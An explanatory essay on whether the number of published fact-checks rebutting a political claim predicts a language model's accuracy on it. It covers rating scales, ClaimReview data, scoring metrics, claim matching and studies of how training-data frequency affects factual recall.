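# Fact-check coverage as a predictor of language-model accuracy on political claims

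## The question and the terms it uses

Fact-checking organizations examine individual public claims and publish a verdict on each. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text that probably include many of these verdicts. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) states that millions of people already rely on chatbots for verification. Is a model's verdict on a political claim more likely to be right when more organizations have rebutted that claim? If so, how much of that accuracy carries over to claims that nobody has checked?

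Two false claims show the difficulty. One is that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had 37 rated checks on its topic page *Obama Birth Certificate* in August 2026, and 32 of them carried one of its two lowest ratings. Other organizations have also checked the claim. Jackson and Kiely (2011), in *Donald, You're Fired!*, went through Donald Trump's version point by point for FactCheck.org. Lead Stories' *Barack Obama's Half Brother Did NOT Prove The Former President Was Born In Kenya* (2020) rebutted a lightly altered copy of a forged Kenyan birth certificate. According to that article, Snopes exposed the original forgery in 2009. Sylvester (2020) also checked an image of a supposed Kenyan birth certificate for Check Your Fact, in *Viral Image Claims To Show Barack Obama's Kenyan Birth Certificate*.

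The other claim is invented but ordinary. A state legislator tells a town meeting that her state cut its road-maintenance budget by a fifth last year, when the budget grew slightly. Almost certainly nobody will publish a fact-check of it. In *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, Stencel, Ryan and colleagues (2023) found that local fact-checkers checked 47 state legislators in the 2022 election year, when there were 7,386 state legislative seats. Half the states had no active local fact-checking outlet. National organizations fill some of the gaps, mostly in high-profile races.

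A model that rejects the Obama claim may be repeating a verdict that appeared many times in its training text, so its success there is weak evidence of how it will handle the road budget claim.

### Fact-checks and their verdicts

A fact-check is a published article in which an organization examines a specific claim and gives a verdict on it. A typical example is O'Rourke (2025), *No, this old news footage doesn't prove...*, which rebuts a Facebook post about Obama's birthplace. PolitiFact published it two days after the post. O'Rourke quotes the post, identifies its footage as a 2016 press conference by an Arizona sheriff, sets out the evidence on Obama's birth, and ends with a rating. The article lists its sources so that readers can retrace the work.

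Several hundred organizations publish articles like this. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active projects on June 1, 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Most are small nonprofits. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organizations, 60.3% identified as nonprofits and 34.8% as for-profit media. Of those that answered the question about coverage, 87.6% covered elections and political claims, down from 95.6% a year earlier.

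Each organization has its own way of expressing a verdict. PolitiFact's scale matters most here because researchers often use its archive to test language models. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, defines six ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
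| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

The article's writer recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides it. Choosing between neighbouring ratings takes editorial judgment, and a model that answers "False" where the panel chose "Pants on Fire" makes a much smaller mistake than one that answers "True".

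PolitiFact also rates a statement on the information available when the speaker made it. In 2014 it gave a rating of False to a governor's claim that Oregon was the most trade-dependent state. Asking a model about that claim today without a date is a slightly different question, because it doesn't specify when the claim was made.

A claim's rebuttal count is the number of fact-checks published by a stated date that rate it false or misleading. The date is needed because counts grow. By April 2011, PolitiFact had published 18 rated items on claims about the birth certificate, roughly half the number on its topic page now. That page also covers related claims, such as one that Kamala Harris is not eligible to be president, so its current total of 32 low ratings is not a strict rebuttal count for one claim. The definition also requires a decision about which ratings count as "misleading". Mostly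 False fits well enough, and Half True is arguable.

Many publishers attach a machine-readable tag called ClaimReview to their fact-checks, which makes counting across organizations easier. However, Data Commons, which distributes a collection of these tags, cautions that each publisher fills them in using its own standards and rating system. "Coverage" is a looser term for whether, and how often, a claim appears in fact-check archives. A rebuttal count of zero means only that a search found no coverage.

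### What the model has read, and how researchers question it

A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers step by step so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in a vast quantity of text, called the training data. The finished model can often reproduce what the text contained, especially facts and phrases that occurred many times, although it does not keep the text to look things up in.

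AI companies can easily collect fact-checks. In the survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, 96.4% of organizations had no paywall on any of their fact-checking content, and 62.8% did not block crawlers, the automated programs that AI companies use to copy web pages. Another 22.6% were unsure whether they blocked them. These figures don't prove that a given article was in a given model's training data. Quelle and Bovet (2023) write in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* that some training data potentially includes fact-checks, which they treat as a primary problem for anyone measuring how well models check facts. This is a form of contamination, the presence in training data of material that lets a model answer a test item without doing the task the test is meant to measure.

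A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data is said to contain little or nothing. A model with a June 2024 cutoff should not have learned O'Rourke's February 2025 article. But it could have learned every earlier rebuttal of the same story, so a claim is not necessarily new to the model just because a fact-check of it appeared after the cutoff.

The simplest way to test a model is zero-shot questioning, which means asking it for a verdict without supplying examples or evidence. In their zero-shot condition, DeVerna and colleagues gave the models only the claim and the name of whoever made it. Some of the models could still use built-in web search, so a zero-shot answer may not come from a model's training alone.

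### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is the share of a model's verdicts that match the reference verdicts, which in this field are usually the fact-checkers' own. A model can score well without distinguishing true claims from false ones. If 90 of 100 test claims are false, a model that answers "false" to everything scores 90%.

Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that guards against this by giving every verdict category equal weight. For one category, say "true", take three counts:

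- TP, the true claims that the model called true
- FP, the false claims that it called true
- FN, the true claims that it called something else

The F1 score for a category is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all categories. *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (2023) gives this formula and recommends macro F1 for imbalanced test sets because it does not favour the majority category.

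Here are two imaginary models on the same 100 claims, 90 false and 10 true:

| | False claims right | True claims right | Accuracy | F1, "false" | F1, "true" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "false" | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Tries to discriminate | 75 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 83% | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The useless model ranks higher on accuracy but lower on macro F1 because of the base rate, which is the share of test claims that carry a given verdict.

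Rebuttal counts make it especially hard to tell accuracy from a habit of answering "false". Fact-checkers rebut a claim only if they find it false or misleading, so a test set of heavily rebutted claims contains hardly any true ones, and a model that calls every claim false would score very well on it.

Scores also depend on how many verdicts the model has to choose from. DeVerna and colleagues describe an earlier study by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reached nearly 70% accuracy on PolitiFact claims when the six ratings were collapsed into true and false. On the full scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% on claims rated True to 47% on those rated Mostly True. Random guessing between true and false would be right about half the time, so the two-way score is only about 20 percentage points better than chance.

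### Three routes to a correct verdict

Suppose a model correctly answers "false" to the claim about Obama's birthplace. It may have recalled the rebuttal and reproduced the verdict that usually accompanies the claim, because its training text repeatedly said that the story is false and that fact-checkers have debunked it.

The model may instead have recalled the facts that settle the claim. Any biography of Obama gives Honolulu as his birthplace. The director of Hawaii's health department also stated that she had seen the original birth record, and two Honolulu newspapers printed notices of the birth in August 1961. A model that has learned any of this can identify the contradiction with the claim, whether or not a fact-checker ever wrote about it.

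The remaining route is for the model to combine facts it knows into an answer it did not learn directly. If the claim were that Obama was born in a U.S. territory before it became a state, the model could check it by combining two facts: Obama was born in Honolulu in 1961, and Hawaii became a state in 1959. For the road budget, this may well be the only route. The model would need to know the spending figures for two successive years, perhaps from two documents, and compare them.

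A correct verdict is a memorized debunking if the model reached it by recalling a rebuttal. It counts as judgment if the model recalled the facts that settle the claim, or combined other facts it knew, and had not learned any rebuttal of that claim. This last condition is needed because fact-checks also contain the settling facts. O'Rourke reports both the health director's statement and the newspaper notices, so a model that cites the notices may have learned them from her article or one of the many like it. When a claim has been rebutted this often, even a well-argued answer will rarely show how the model reached its verdict. The road budget is a cleaner test because there was no rebuttal to learn.

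Some correct verdicts involve none of these routes. A model might answer "false" to anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory, or its developer might have trained it to push back on particular subjects. In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked seven chatbot set-ups leading and neutral questions about nine conspiracy theories, including the one about Obama's birthplace. In *Just Asking Questions* (2025), they concluded that companies design their safeguards selectively, with particular attention to avoiding the appearance of racism and to subjects such as the September 11 attacks. They inferred this from the chatbots' answers, without access to the training data or the companies' instructions, and those chatbots are now old. But if they are right, a model could reject the claim about Obama's birthplace for reasons unrelated to how many fact-checks it was trained on.

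### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a language model is more likely to give a correct verdict on a false political claim when the claim's rebuttal count is higher, with other features held fixed.

The condition "with other features held fixed" matters because fact-checkers do not choose claims at random. Adair explains that PolitiFact picks the most newsworthy and significant ones, and that its staff ask whether a statement is likely to be passed on and repeated. Heavily rebutted claims therefore also tend to be famous and long-lived, and a model could learn the facts about them from plenty of ordinary news coverage. A model would very likely know where Obama was born even if PolitiFact had never existed. A fair comparison needs claims that match in fame, age, subject, wording, plausibility and how easy it is to find the facts that settle them, but that differ in how many organizations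 rebutted them. It also needs true claims, to check that the model has not just become more likely to say "false".

The number of fact-checks a claim has received could relate to model accuracy in three ways. It may have no effect, so that accuracy is the same at zero fact-checks as at thirty once the claims' other features match. Accuracy may jump at the first fact-check and then stay flat, as one would expect if a single clear fact-check were enough for the model to learn the verdict. Or accuracy may rise with each additional fact-check, but by less and less as it nears 100%.

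A jump in accuracy at the first rebuttal is easy to confuse with a gradual rise as rebuttals accumulate. Suppose accuracy on matched claims is 70% with no rebuttals. With a jump, it might be 85% at one rebuttal and still 85% at thirty. With a gradual rise, it might be 72% at one, 78% at five and 85% at thirty. An experimenter who compared only unchecked claims with claims rebutted thirty times would find a 15-point gap in both cases. The finding that models reject fabrications more often when a fact-check exists is also compatible with both patterns, and, if the checked claims were also better known, with rebuttals having no effect. Distinguishing the two patterns requires matched claims with one rebuttal, with a handful and with dozens, but most direct tests so far have sorted claims only into checked and unchecked.

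## Counting how often a claim has been publicly rebutted

No archive provides a count of rebuttals per claim, so researchers have to produce one before they can sort claims into those with one rebuttal, a handful or dozens. Each fact-check article addresses a claim as someone worded it on a particular occasion. To count rebuttals, a researcher has to decide which articles concern the same claim, which ratings amount to a rebuttal, and which articles appeared early enough for the model to have learned from them. Two careful researchers can decide differently, and their totals for the same claim may then differ by a factor of two or three.

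### Inside a ClaimReview record

Most attempts to count start from ClaimReview tags. Ryan (2024), in *What exactly is the Fact-Check Insights dataset?*, goes through the fields one at a time, using a PolitiFact article about something the singer Taylor Swift wrote about the politician Marsha Blackburn. These are the fields that matter most for a count:

| Field | Content | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
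| claimReviewed | The claim | Blackburn voted against reauthorizing the Violence Against Women Act |
| itemReviewed.author.name | Whoever made the claim | Taylor Swift |
| itemReviewed.datePublished | Date of the claim | October 7, 2018 |
| itemReviewed.name | Where the claim appeared | In an Instagram post |
| author.name | The fact-checking organization | PolitiFact |
| datePublished | Date of the fact-check | October 9, 2018 |
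| url | Address of the article | A page on PolitiFact's site |
| reviewRating.alternateName | The verdict in words | Mostly True |
| reviewRating.ratingValue | The verdict as a number | 8, on a scale from 0 to 10 |

This record adds nothing to a rebuttal count, because PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True.

The numerical rating is little help across publishers because, as Ryan warns, it is not standardized. Organizations without a numerical scale leave it blank, and so does PolitiFact when it gives a verdict outside its usual six ratings. Anyone counting rebuttals therefore has to use the verdict in words, which may be a rating like "Half True" or a short phrase like "No evidence", in any of several dozen languages. These verdicts then have to be sorted into rebuttals and everything else.

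Each record has its own identifier, but claims have none, so if five organizations rebut the same rumour, they produce five records, each wording the rumour differently, and nothing in the data links them.

Records can also undercount rebuttals. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Changes Eligibility for Fact Check Rich Results*, Google limited how many fact-checks a page could carry and still qualify for a special display in search results. An article covering eight claims from a debate may therefore produce only one record.

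### Where to find the records

Data Commons' *Download Fact Check Data* offers Google's data as a historical research dataset and a live feed. Both contain the ClaimReview tags but not the text of the articles. The historical dataset began with selected fact-checks from five American publishers, including PolitiFact and Snopes, and Data Commons says it is not representative of all the ClaimReview tags on the web. The feed refreshes daily but covers only records that publishers created with Google's tools.

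Google's fact-check data has large gaps. Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation Multilingual Misinformation & Its Evolution*, found 54,150 unique fact-checks in the data they took from Google. Many organizations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network were missing, so they collected articles directly from those organizations' websites. After merging and cleaning, they had 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages. A count from Google's data alone would have missed roughly four-fifths of them.

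The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, maintains a better starting point called Fact-Check Insights, which had more than 200,000 records when Ryan described it in 2024. The lab admits only organizations that meet the standards for its own database of fact-checkers. This filter is useful because, as Google points out, any publisher can add the tag to an article, so an unfiltered count could include a partisan site's "fact-check" of its opponents. The lab also removes some duplicates and standardizes organizations' names, so distinct organizations are easier to count, but it otherwise leaves the records as the publishers submitted them.

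The archives of PolitiFact and Snopes each cover only one organization's work, so neither can show how many organizations rebutted a claim. They do contain full articles written to one organization's editorial standards, and researchers have built well-known test sets from them.

### Why recent claims have fewer records

In June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would stop displaying ClaimReview information in its search results. Until then, a result for a tagged article could include a short summary that marked it as a fact-check. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* cites more than 120 million views of these summaries in the European Union over six months of 2024.

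Google dropped only the display of ClaimReview in Search and the related reports in its tools for website owners. It said that page rankings would not change and that uses of the tag outside Search were unaffected. Some accounts nevertheless described the change as the end of ClaimReview itself, and UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, wrote that Google had decided to end the program. The tag is an open standard, so publishers can keep using it, and Google's *Fact Check Tools API* describes how programs can search fact-checks and publishers can add new records.

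Still, publishers have lost the most visible reward for tagging their work. Angie Drobnic Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, reported in an article for Poynter (2025) that Adair was urging them to keep tagging, partly because the tags might inform AI search results. Funding has also shrunk. In January 2025, Meta ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States, which had paid organizations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram. UTS adds that Google stopped funding AAP FactCheck, an Australian fact-checking organization.

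The number of records was already declining before Google's announcement. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 claims from the Duke collection dated between January 2019 and April 2024, or about 3,350 a month. Their second download, for November 2023 to August 2025, contained 26,992 records, or about 1,230 a month. Google's change came too late in that period to explain much of the drop. Closures don't explain it either, since the number of active fact-checking projects in Ryan's 2026 census was only 6% below its 2024 peak. Organizations may be publishing less, tagging less of what they publish, or sending fewer records to Duke. The pandemic years may also have been unusually busy.

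At those monthly rates, three records for a claim from 2025 correspond to about eight for one from 2021, so the same count means different things in the two years. Comparing claims of similar age avoids most of this problem.

### Which claims get into the archives

Guo and colleagues sorted the fact-checkers' ratings into three groups. Of the 214,646 claims, 76.3% were in the "False" group, which includes ratings such as Misleading and Mostly False, 19.4% were in "Not Clear", and 4.3% were in "True". A model that always answered "false" would therefore match about three-quarters of the verdicts.

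"Not Clear" verdicts are hard to count because they include Half True and Mixture, but also Missing Context, which fact-checkers often give to claims that are literally accurate but misleading. Counting every "Not Clear" verdict as a rebuttal would raise the total by about a quarter, while leaving them all out would discard some articles in which fact-checkers plainly tell readers not to believe the claim.

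The mix of verdicts also differs between organizations. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites earlier research in which True and Mostly True verdicts made up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's. The Duke collection covers much more than American politics. Nearly 30% of its claims are about politics and government, and 31.6% are in English.

True verdicts are rare because of what fact-checkers choose to check. People doubt plenty of accurate claims. Wack and Warren collected posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to verify in January and February 2026. Grok rated 19,042 of the posts either true or false, and 51.4% of those were rated true. Grok makes mistakes. When the researchers gave a sample of the posts to another AI system, Perplexity, it agreed with about four in five of the true or false verdicts it could assess. But even a fairly high error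 rate would leave the share of true claims far above 4.3%.

According to Quelle and colleagues, selection also depends on organizations' missions and funding, whether a claim has already gone viral, and how many fact-checkers a region has. These influences affect which words appear in claims with more than one fact-check. Between March 2020 and March 2022, "Thunberg" was about nine times as common in those claims as in claims with only one, and "Soros" about four times. "School", "city", "teacher" and "tax" were less than half as common. Even if one organization checked the false claim about a state's road budget, a second probably would not.

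### Deciding whether two records concern the same claim

Claim matching usually begins with a sentence-embedding model, a program that converts a sentence into a long list of numbers called a vector. The model is trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Quelle and colleagues used LaBSE, which works across at least 109 languages, so a rumour in Spanish should get a vector close to that of its English translation.

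The next step is to compare the vectors. For two vectors *a* and *b*, the usual measure is their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The formula multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated sentences score much lower. Comparing every pair among 251,590 fact-checks would take about 32 billion calculations, so the researchers used a faster search that finds each claim's probable nearest neighbours.

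They then set a threshold, linked every pair of fact-checks that scored above it, and treated each connected group as a single claim. If A is linked to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same group, even if A and C are too different to be linked directly. A fact-check with no links is the only one found for its claim.

The choice of threshold changes the results a great deal:

| Threshold | Fact-checks with no match | Fact-checks with at least one match |
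|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67.6% | 32.4% |
| 0.875 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 0.9 | 92.9% | 7.1% |

At the lowest of these thresholds, about a third of fact-checks share their claim with another fact-check. At the highest, one in fourteen does.

Quelle and colleagues chose 0.875, partly because the groups were furthest apart at that value. They also had people inspect the least similar pair in each of 100 groups, and seven of the pairs concerned different claims. This is a reasonable check on false matches but reveals little about missed ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may have failed to connect some fact-checks of the same claim.

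They report that "more than 21,000 claims" received multiple fact-checks at this threshold, but this looks like a count of fact-checks rather than of distinct claims. One of their analyses covers 8,362 groups, and their groups contain 2.52 fact-checks on average, which gives about 21,000 fact-checks. The number of distinct claims with more than one fact-check was probably closer to 8,400.

An earlier study, *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (Singh, Bontcheva and Scarton, 2021), found a similar share for a single topic. It examined 10,381 debunks that members of an international alliance of fact-checkers published in 2020, and found that 1,070 of them (10.3%) repeated an earlier debunk by a different organization. This figure leaves out the original debunk in each case, so it would be higher under Quelle and colleagues' method.

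*MultiClaimNet* (Panchendrarajan, Míguez and Zubiaga, 2025) paired each of about 204,000 fact-checked claims with its nearest neighbour, and accepted a match only when three language models all classified the two claims as the same. A further round of merging produced 30,900 groups containing 85,300 claims. About 42% of the original claims therefore had at least one match, compared with 11.8% in the study by Quelle and colleagues. The two collections differ, but the matching method probably accounts for part of the gap.

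Language models don't group claims consistently either. On the nearest-neighbour pairs, any two of the three models gave the same answer 77% to 80% of the time. On the harder pairs, which the researchers used to decide whether to merge separate groups, agreement fell to between 41% and 69%. Panchendrarajan and colleagues also note that a statement containing two claims can wrongly join two groups. Chains of linked fact-checks can also join different claims over time, since a rumour changes as people retell it. Quelle and colleagues found that the average similarity between fact-checks that were in the same group but not directly linked fell from 0.8 to 0.73 within a year.

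Most groups are very small under either method. Groups in MultiClaimNet's largest dataset average 2.76 claims, and the biggest has 54. Few claims with thirty rebuttals would therefore be available to compare with claims that have one, and matching errors would make the comparison even less reliable.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to count the rebuttals of a claim that Governor Lane's budget closed 40 rural hospitals. A search returns ten records, all rated False. The governor is fictional, as are the organizations, dates and similarity scores below.

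| Record | Claim as recorded | Publisher and date | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Governor Lane's budget closed 40 rural hospitals | Organization A, February 2024 | Record 2, 1.00 |
| 2 | Governor Lane's budget closed 40 rural hospitals | Newspaper B, reprinting record 1, February 2024 | Record 1, 1.00 |
| 3 | Lane's budget shut 40 hospitals in rural areas | Organization C, March 2024 | Record 1, 0.92 |
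| 4 | Lane has closed dozens of rural hospitals | Organization A, September 2024 | Record 3, 0.85 |
| 5 | Lane is shutting country hospitals to save money | Organization D, October 2024 | Record 4, 0.83 |
| 6 | Photo shows a hospital that Lane's budget closed | Organization E, November 2024 | Record 1, 0.82 |
| 7 | Lane's budget closed 40 rural clinics | Organization C, April 2024 | Record 1, 0.86 |
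| 8 | Lane's predecessor closed a city hospital | Organization D, May 2024 | Record 1, 0.78 |
| 9 | Lane cut bus routes in rural counties | Organization E, January 2024 | Record 1, 0.71 |
| 10 | The state has the fewest rural doctors in the country | Organization A, June 2023 | Record 1, 0.66 |

At a threshold of 0.875, only records 1 to 3 form a group, so the count is three. At 0.80, records 4 to 7 join them and the count is seven. Record 5 joins the group only because it resembles record 4, which resembles record 3.

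Neither total is clearly right. A person reading the list would probably accept record 4, which makes the same accusation in vaguer terms. Record 7 concerns clinics, and a fact-checker could rebut it without saying anything about hospitals. The photo in record 6 could have its own problems, such as showing a hospital in another state.

A strict rebuttal count leaves out record 2, because Newspaper B reprinted the fact-check without doing any checking of its own. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview)* told publishers not to repeat the same fact-check on several pages of one site, but that does not prevent copies on different sites. Organization A also appears twice in the larger group, with two separate articles. A count of organizations that independently rejected the claim would include A once, while an estimate of how much debunking text a model might have read would include both articles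 and perhaps the reprint.

Then there is the date. Suppose the model's knowledge cutoff is the end of June 2024. Records 4, 5 and 6 appeared later, so they drop out. Here are the totals under each rule:

| Counting rule | Threshold 0.875 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 3 | 7 |
| Fact-checks, without the reprint | 2 | 6 |
| Distinct organizations, without the reprint | 2 | 4 |
| Fact-checks up to June 2024, without the reprint | 2 | 3 |
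| Distinct organizations up to June 2024, without the reprint | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who uses the lower threshold without a cutoff might class this claim as heavily rebutted, even though the model could have learned from at most three fact-checks.

Real claims accumulate rebuttals in the same way. Singh and colleagues traced the false claim that a diet rich in alkaline foods eliminates the coronavirus. Fact-checkers debunked it in Spain in March 2020, in Indonesia and the United States about a month later, in Turkey in September and in Brazil in December. The training data of a model with a June 2020 cutoff could have included three of those five debunks.

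The exact cutoff matters less for most claims, because repeats come quickly. In MultiClaimNet, half of the repeats fall within 1.6 days of the first claim in the group, and three-quarters within about a month. Long-lived claims are likely to straddle a cutoff, and they also have the most time to collect rebuttals. Guo and colleagues used the claim's date when they didn't have the fact-check's date, which could place a fact-check slightly too early. If a model can search the web, the relevant date is the day someone asks the question.

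### When a search finds no records

A claim with a rebuttal count of zero may still have been publicly rebutted. ClaimReview began in 2015, years after Snopes and FactCheck.org first rebutted claims about Obama's birthplace. A search of ClaimReview records will miss those articles, and other rebuttals from the years when the story was most prominent, unless the publishers tagged them later.

Many rebuttals appear outside fact-checks. A newspaper may report that Hawaii's health director has seen Barack Obama's original birth record. A Wikipedia article may describe a rumour as false and explain where it started. On X, volunteers write Community Notes, short corrections that the platform displays under a post if enough contributors find them helpful. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 968 had a displayed note. These notes can reach many readers without leaving a ClaimReview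 record.

The matching method sometimes misses records that exist. In the Governor Lane example, a researcher who started from the wording in record 5 and used a threshold of 0.875 would find no other fact-checks of the claim.

Some claims in an "unchecked" group will therefore have had public rebuttals that a model could have learned, so a correct answer on them is weaker evidence of judgment. Researchers can reduce the problem by searching the fact-checkers' own sites, news archives and Wikipedia as well as ClaimReview, and by stating which sources they searched and when. A thorough search might find a rebuttal even of the road budget claim, since a local reporter could have printed the correct figures the next morning.

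### How often fact-checkers agree with each other

Counting rebuttals treats each verdict as correct, as does scoring a model against fact-checkers' verdicts. The best available evidence on whether fact-checkers agree comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which collected 1,671,841 fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The study compared the chatbots' ratings of a sample of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Grok's replies on X agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, both significantly lower. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, outside X, came closer to the fact-checkers' own level of agreement and did not differ significantly from it.

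Wack and Warren report different figures from the same study, apparently from a later version. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, while Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. These figures shrink the gap between Grok and the professionals from about ten percentage points to less than two. That is a large change, but a sample of 100 posts has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, and the figures may not refer to the same version of Grok.

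Agreement of about 60% may be less poor than it sounds, because some disagreements are only partial. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and that one said "true" and the other "false" in only 13.6% of cases. In the remaining third, their ratings differed by less. Fact-checkers may well show a similar pattern.

The archives appear to show much more agreement. Quelle and colleagues found that more than 90% of the fact-checks in a group carried the group's most common verdict, at any threshold above 0.825. But two fact-checks that disagreed would still score 50%, because one of them always counts as carrying the most common verdict. False verdicts are also so frequent that fact-checks often agree by chance. With the mix that Guo and colleagues report, two records picked at random would fall into the same category about 62% of the time.

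Selection probably explains some of the difference as well. The fact-checkers in the Grok study rated posts that the researchers gave them, including ambiguous ones. Organizations that publish fact-checks choose their own subjects, and several are more likely to check the same claim if it is clearly false and widely shared. The reference verdict on a claim with ten rebuttals is therefore probably more reliable than a single fact-checker's verdict on a claim that nobody had examined before, so a model could score higher on heavily rebutted claims even if it judged both kinds equally well.

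## How rebuttals in training text could change a model's answers

A rebuttal can affect what a model answers from memory only if its text, or a copy of it, was in the training data and had a lasting effect on the model. Researchers have studied this process far more for ordinary facts, such as birthplaces and capital cities, than for fact-checks. Their results give good reason to think that repetition matters, but they don't apply directly to fact-checks, because a page about Dante's birthplace states the answer to a quiz question, while a fact-check repeats a falsehood in order to deny it.

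### Facts that appear often

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how much a model's ability to answer a question depends on the number of training documents about it. For example, for the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They used a program that recognizes named people, places and things to search several of the text collections used to train early language models.

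The count is crude because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

Even so, accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. Most of the trivia facts appeared between 100 and 100,000 times. Very few political claims have even thirty fact-checks, so a claim discussed only in fact-checks would usually be at the low end of this curve.

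Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at people's answers to a different set of questions and found that people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. This is evidence against difficulty as the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the people had the necessary text in front of them.

The researchers got stronger evidence by retraining. They first trained a model on C4, a large web collection. They then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many documents. Both did badly on questions that had few, so the deletion made little difference there. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, including many documents that only mentioned the two names. The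 experiment therefore shows that text about a subject causes better answers on it, but not which kind of text improves them. The same deletion for Obama's birthplace would remove biographies and news reports along with the fact-checks.

More recent work has used OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training text and snapshots of the models from throughout training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The logarithm of a fact's document count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Going from one document to ten therefore raises the probability of recall about as much as going from ten to a hundred. If rebuttals worked the same way, the first few would matter most.

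Liu and colleagues also found that a cut-off of 108 documents best separated the English facts that the model recalled from those that it didn't. This is weak evidence that a fact needs 108 documents to be recalled. The cut-off sorted 82% of the facts correctly, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so guessing "recalled" for every fact would do nearly as well. The model also got roughly 200 of the facts above the cut-off wrong.

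In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled every mention of a person, place or thing in Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", then trained twelve small models on that text alone. The models reached 7.4% accuracy on a standard set of questions, but 66% on questions where the two relevant names often appeared together. During training, they both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. They learned facts better from text that referred to its subjects by name. By that logic, a fact-check that says "Barack Obama" and "Kenya" should have more effect than one that mostly refers to "the claim in the viral post".

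Developers also update finished models by training them further on new text, and recent fact-checks could enter a model that way. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) imitated such an update in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* They trained three models on the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages connected with 100 people and places, and tested the models after each pass. The strongest predictor of whether a model learned the new facts was how often the person or place had appeared in its original training data. The models learned new facts about frequently mentioned people and places but often lost them in later passes, and they learned little or nothing about those rarely mentioned.

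This suggests that the same number of rebuttals could affect a model's answers quite differently from one claim to another. A model would be more likely to learn from a new fact-check about Obama than from an equally clear one about a little-known state legislator, because it has already learned so much about Obama.

### How long a model retains a fact between encounters

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) suggest why models do so badly on rare facts. They resumed training OLMo from saved snapshots and inserted short passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. In two versions of the experiment, they trained the model on each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. A step is one adjustment of the model's numerical parameters after it processes a batch of text.

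At each encounter, the probability that the model gave to the right words jumped. It then fell as training continued on other material. The researchers describe the decline with a simple formula:

change in *R* ≈ −*a* × log(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

*R* is the share of the improvement that remains, and *a* is the speed of forgetting. *t*₁ and *t*₂ are two times, measured in steps since the peak that followed the last encounter. Because of the logarithm, the model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100.

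If the next encounter comes before the improvement has vanished, the gains build up until the model starts to give the fact as an answer. If the improvement vanishes completely in every gap, no gains build up, and longer training won't help. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They describe it as theoretical and expect it to differ between facts. They estimated when the improvement would vanish completely by extending a fitted line.

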